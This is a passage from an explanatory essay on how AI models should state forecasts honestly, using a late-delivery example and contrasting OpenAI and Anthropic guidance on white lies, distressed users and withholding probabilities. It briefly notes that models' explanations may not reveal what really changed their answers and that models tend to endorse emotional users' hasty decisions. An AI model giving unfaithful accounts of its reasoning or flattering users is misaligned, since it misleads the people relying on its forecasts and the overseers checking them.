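> I'd put the chance that the next delivery is late at just over 50%. Four of the last ten were late, the worst by six days. About one in five deliveries from similar suppliers is late, but a record like this one is three times as common before a late delivery as before a punctual one. That raises the chance to a little over 40%. I added about ten points because this buyer has sounded alarmed before 60% of late deliveries and 40% of punctual ones. The report doesn't explain the alarm, so I'd ask the buyer whether something has changed.

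If the buyer were a habitual alarmist, the model would answer a little over 40% and explain that this buyer sounds alarmed whether or not deliveries are late. The suggestion to ask the buyer is useful in both cases because a specific cause would be better evidence than the tone.

The sentence about the ten points helps only if it is true. Models' explanations don't reliably reveal what changed their answers, so a model that has read the alarmed report may not be able to report how much the alarm changed its forecast. It would be safer to have the model forecast from a plain list of the facts first and then calculate the adjustment from the buyer's record. The manager could then check the calculation behind the ten points.

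### Distressed readers

Suppose the manager adds, "I could lose my job over this." The model can first say that this sounds very stressful and put the most useful next step near the top. But the manager's fear isn't evidence about the delivery, so the forecast should still be just over 50%. Lowering it to comfort the manager would make a backup order seem less necessary, which could put the manager's job at greater risk.

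Both developers separate warmth from accuracy in this way, and they forbid even white lies. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. OpenAI rejects the reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry". In the reply it prefers, the model expresses sympathy, admits that it can't predict her response, and offers to talk about rebuilding trust.

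Anthropic gives the example of someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not simply say that nothing could have been done. It can point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, and that the person's grief shows how much they cared. Anthropic permits this choice of emphasis as long as it doesn't deceive the person.

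In practice, models may find it hard to keep warmth and judgement apart, as their readiness to endorse emotional users' hasty decisions suggests.

Sometimes it is kindest to leave the probability out. Anthropic notes that a person facing a difficult diagnosis may want to talk about it without hearing how likely a treatment is to work, and says Claude may need to find out gently what they want to know. OpenAI may allow less room for this, because it counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a lie of omission, unless someone has explicitly asked for it to be withheld. A model can respect both positions by asking the patient whether they want the figures. A patient who says yes should get the same figures as a doctor who asks about the same case.
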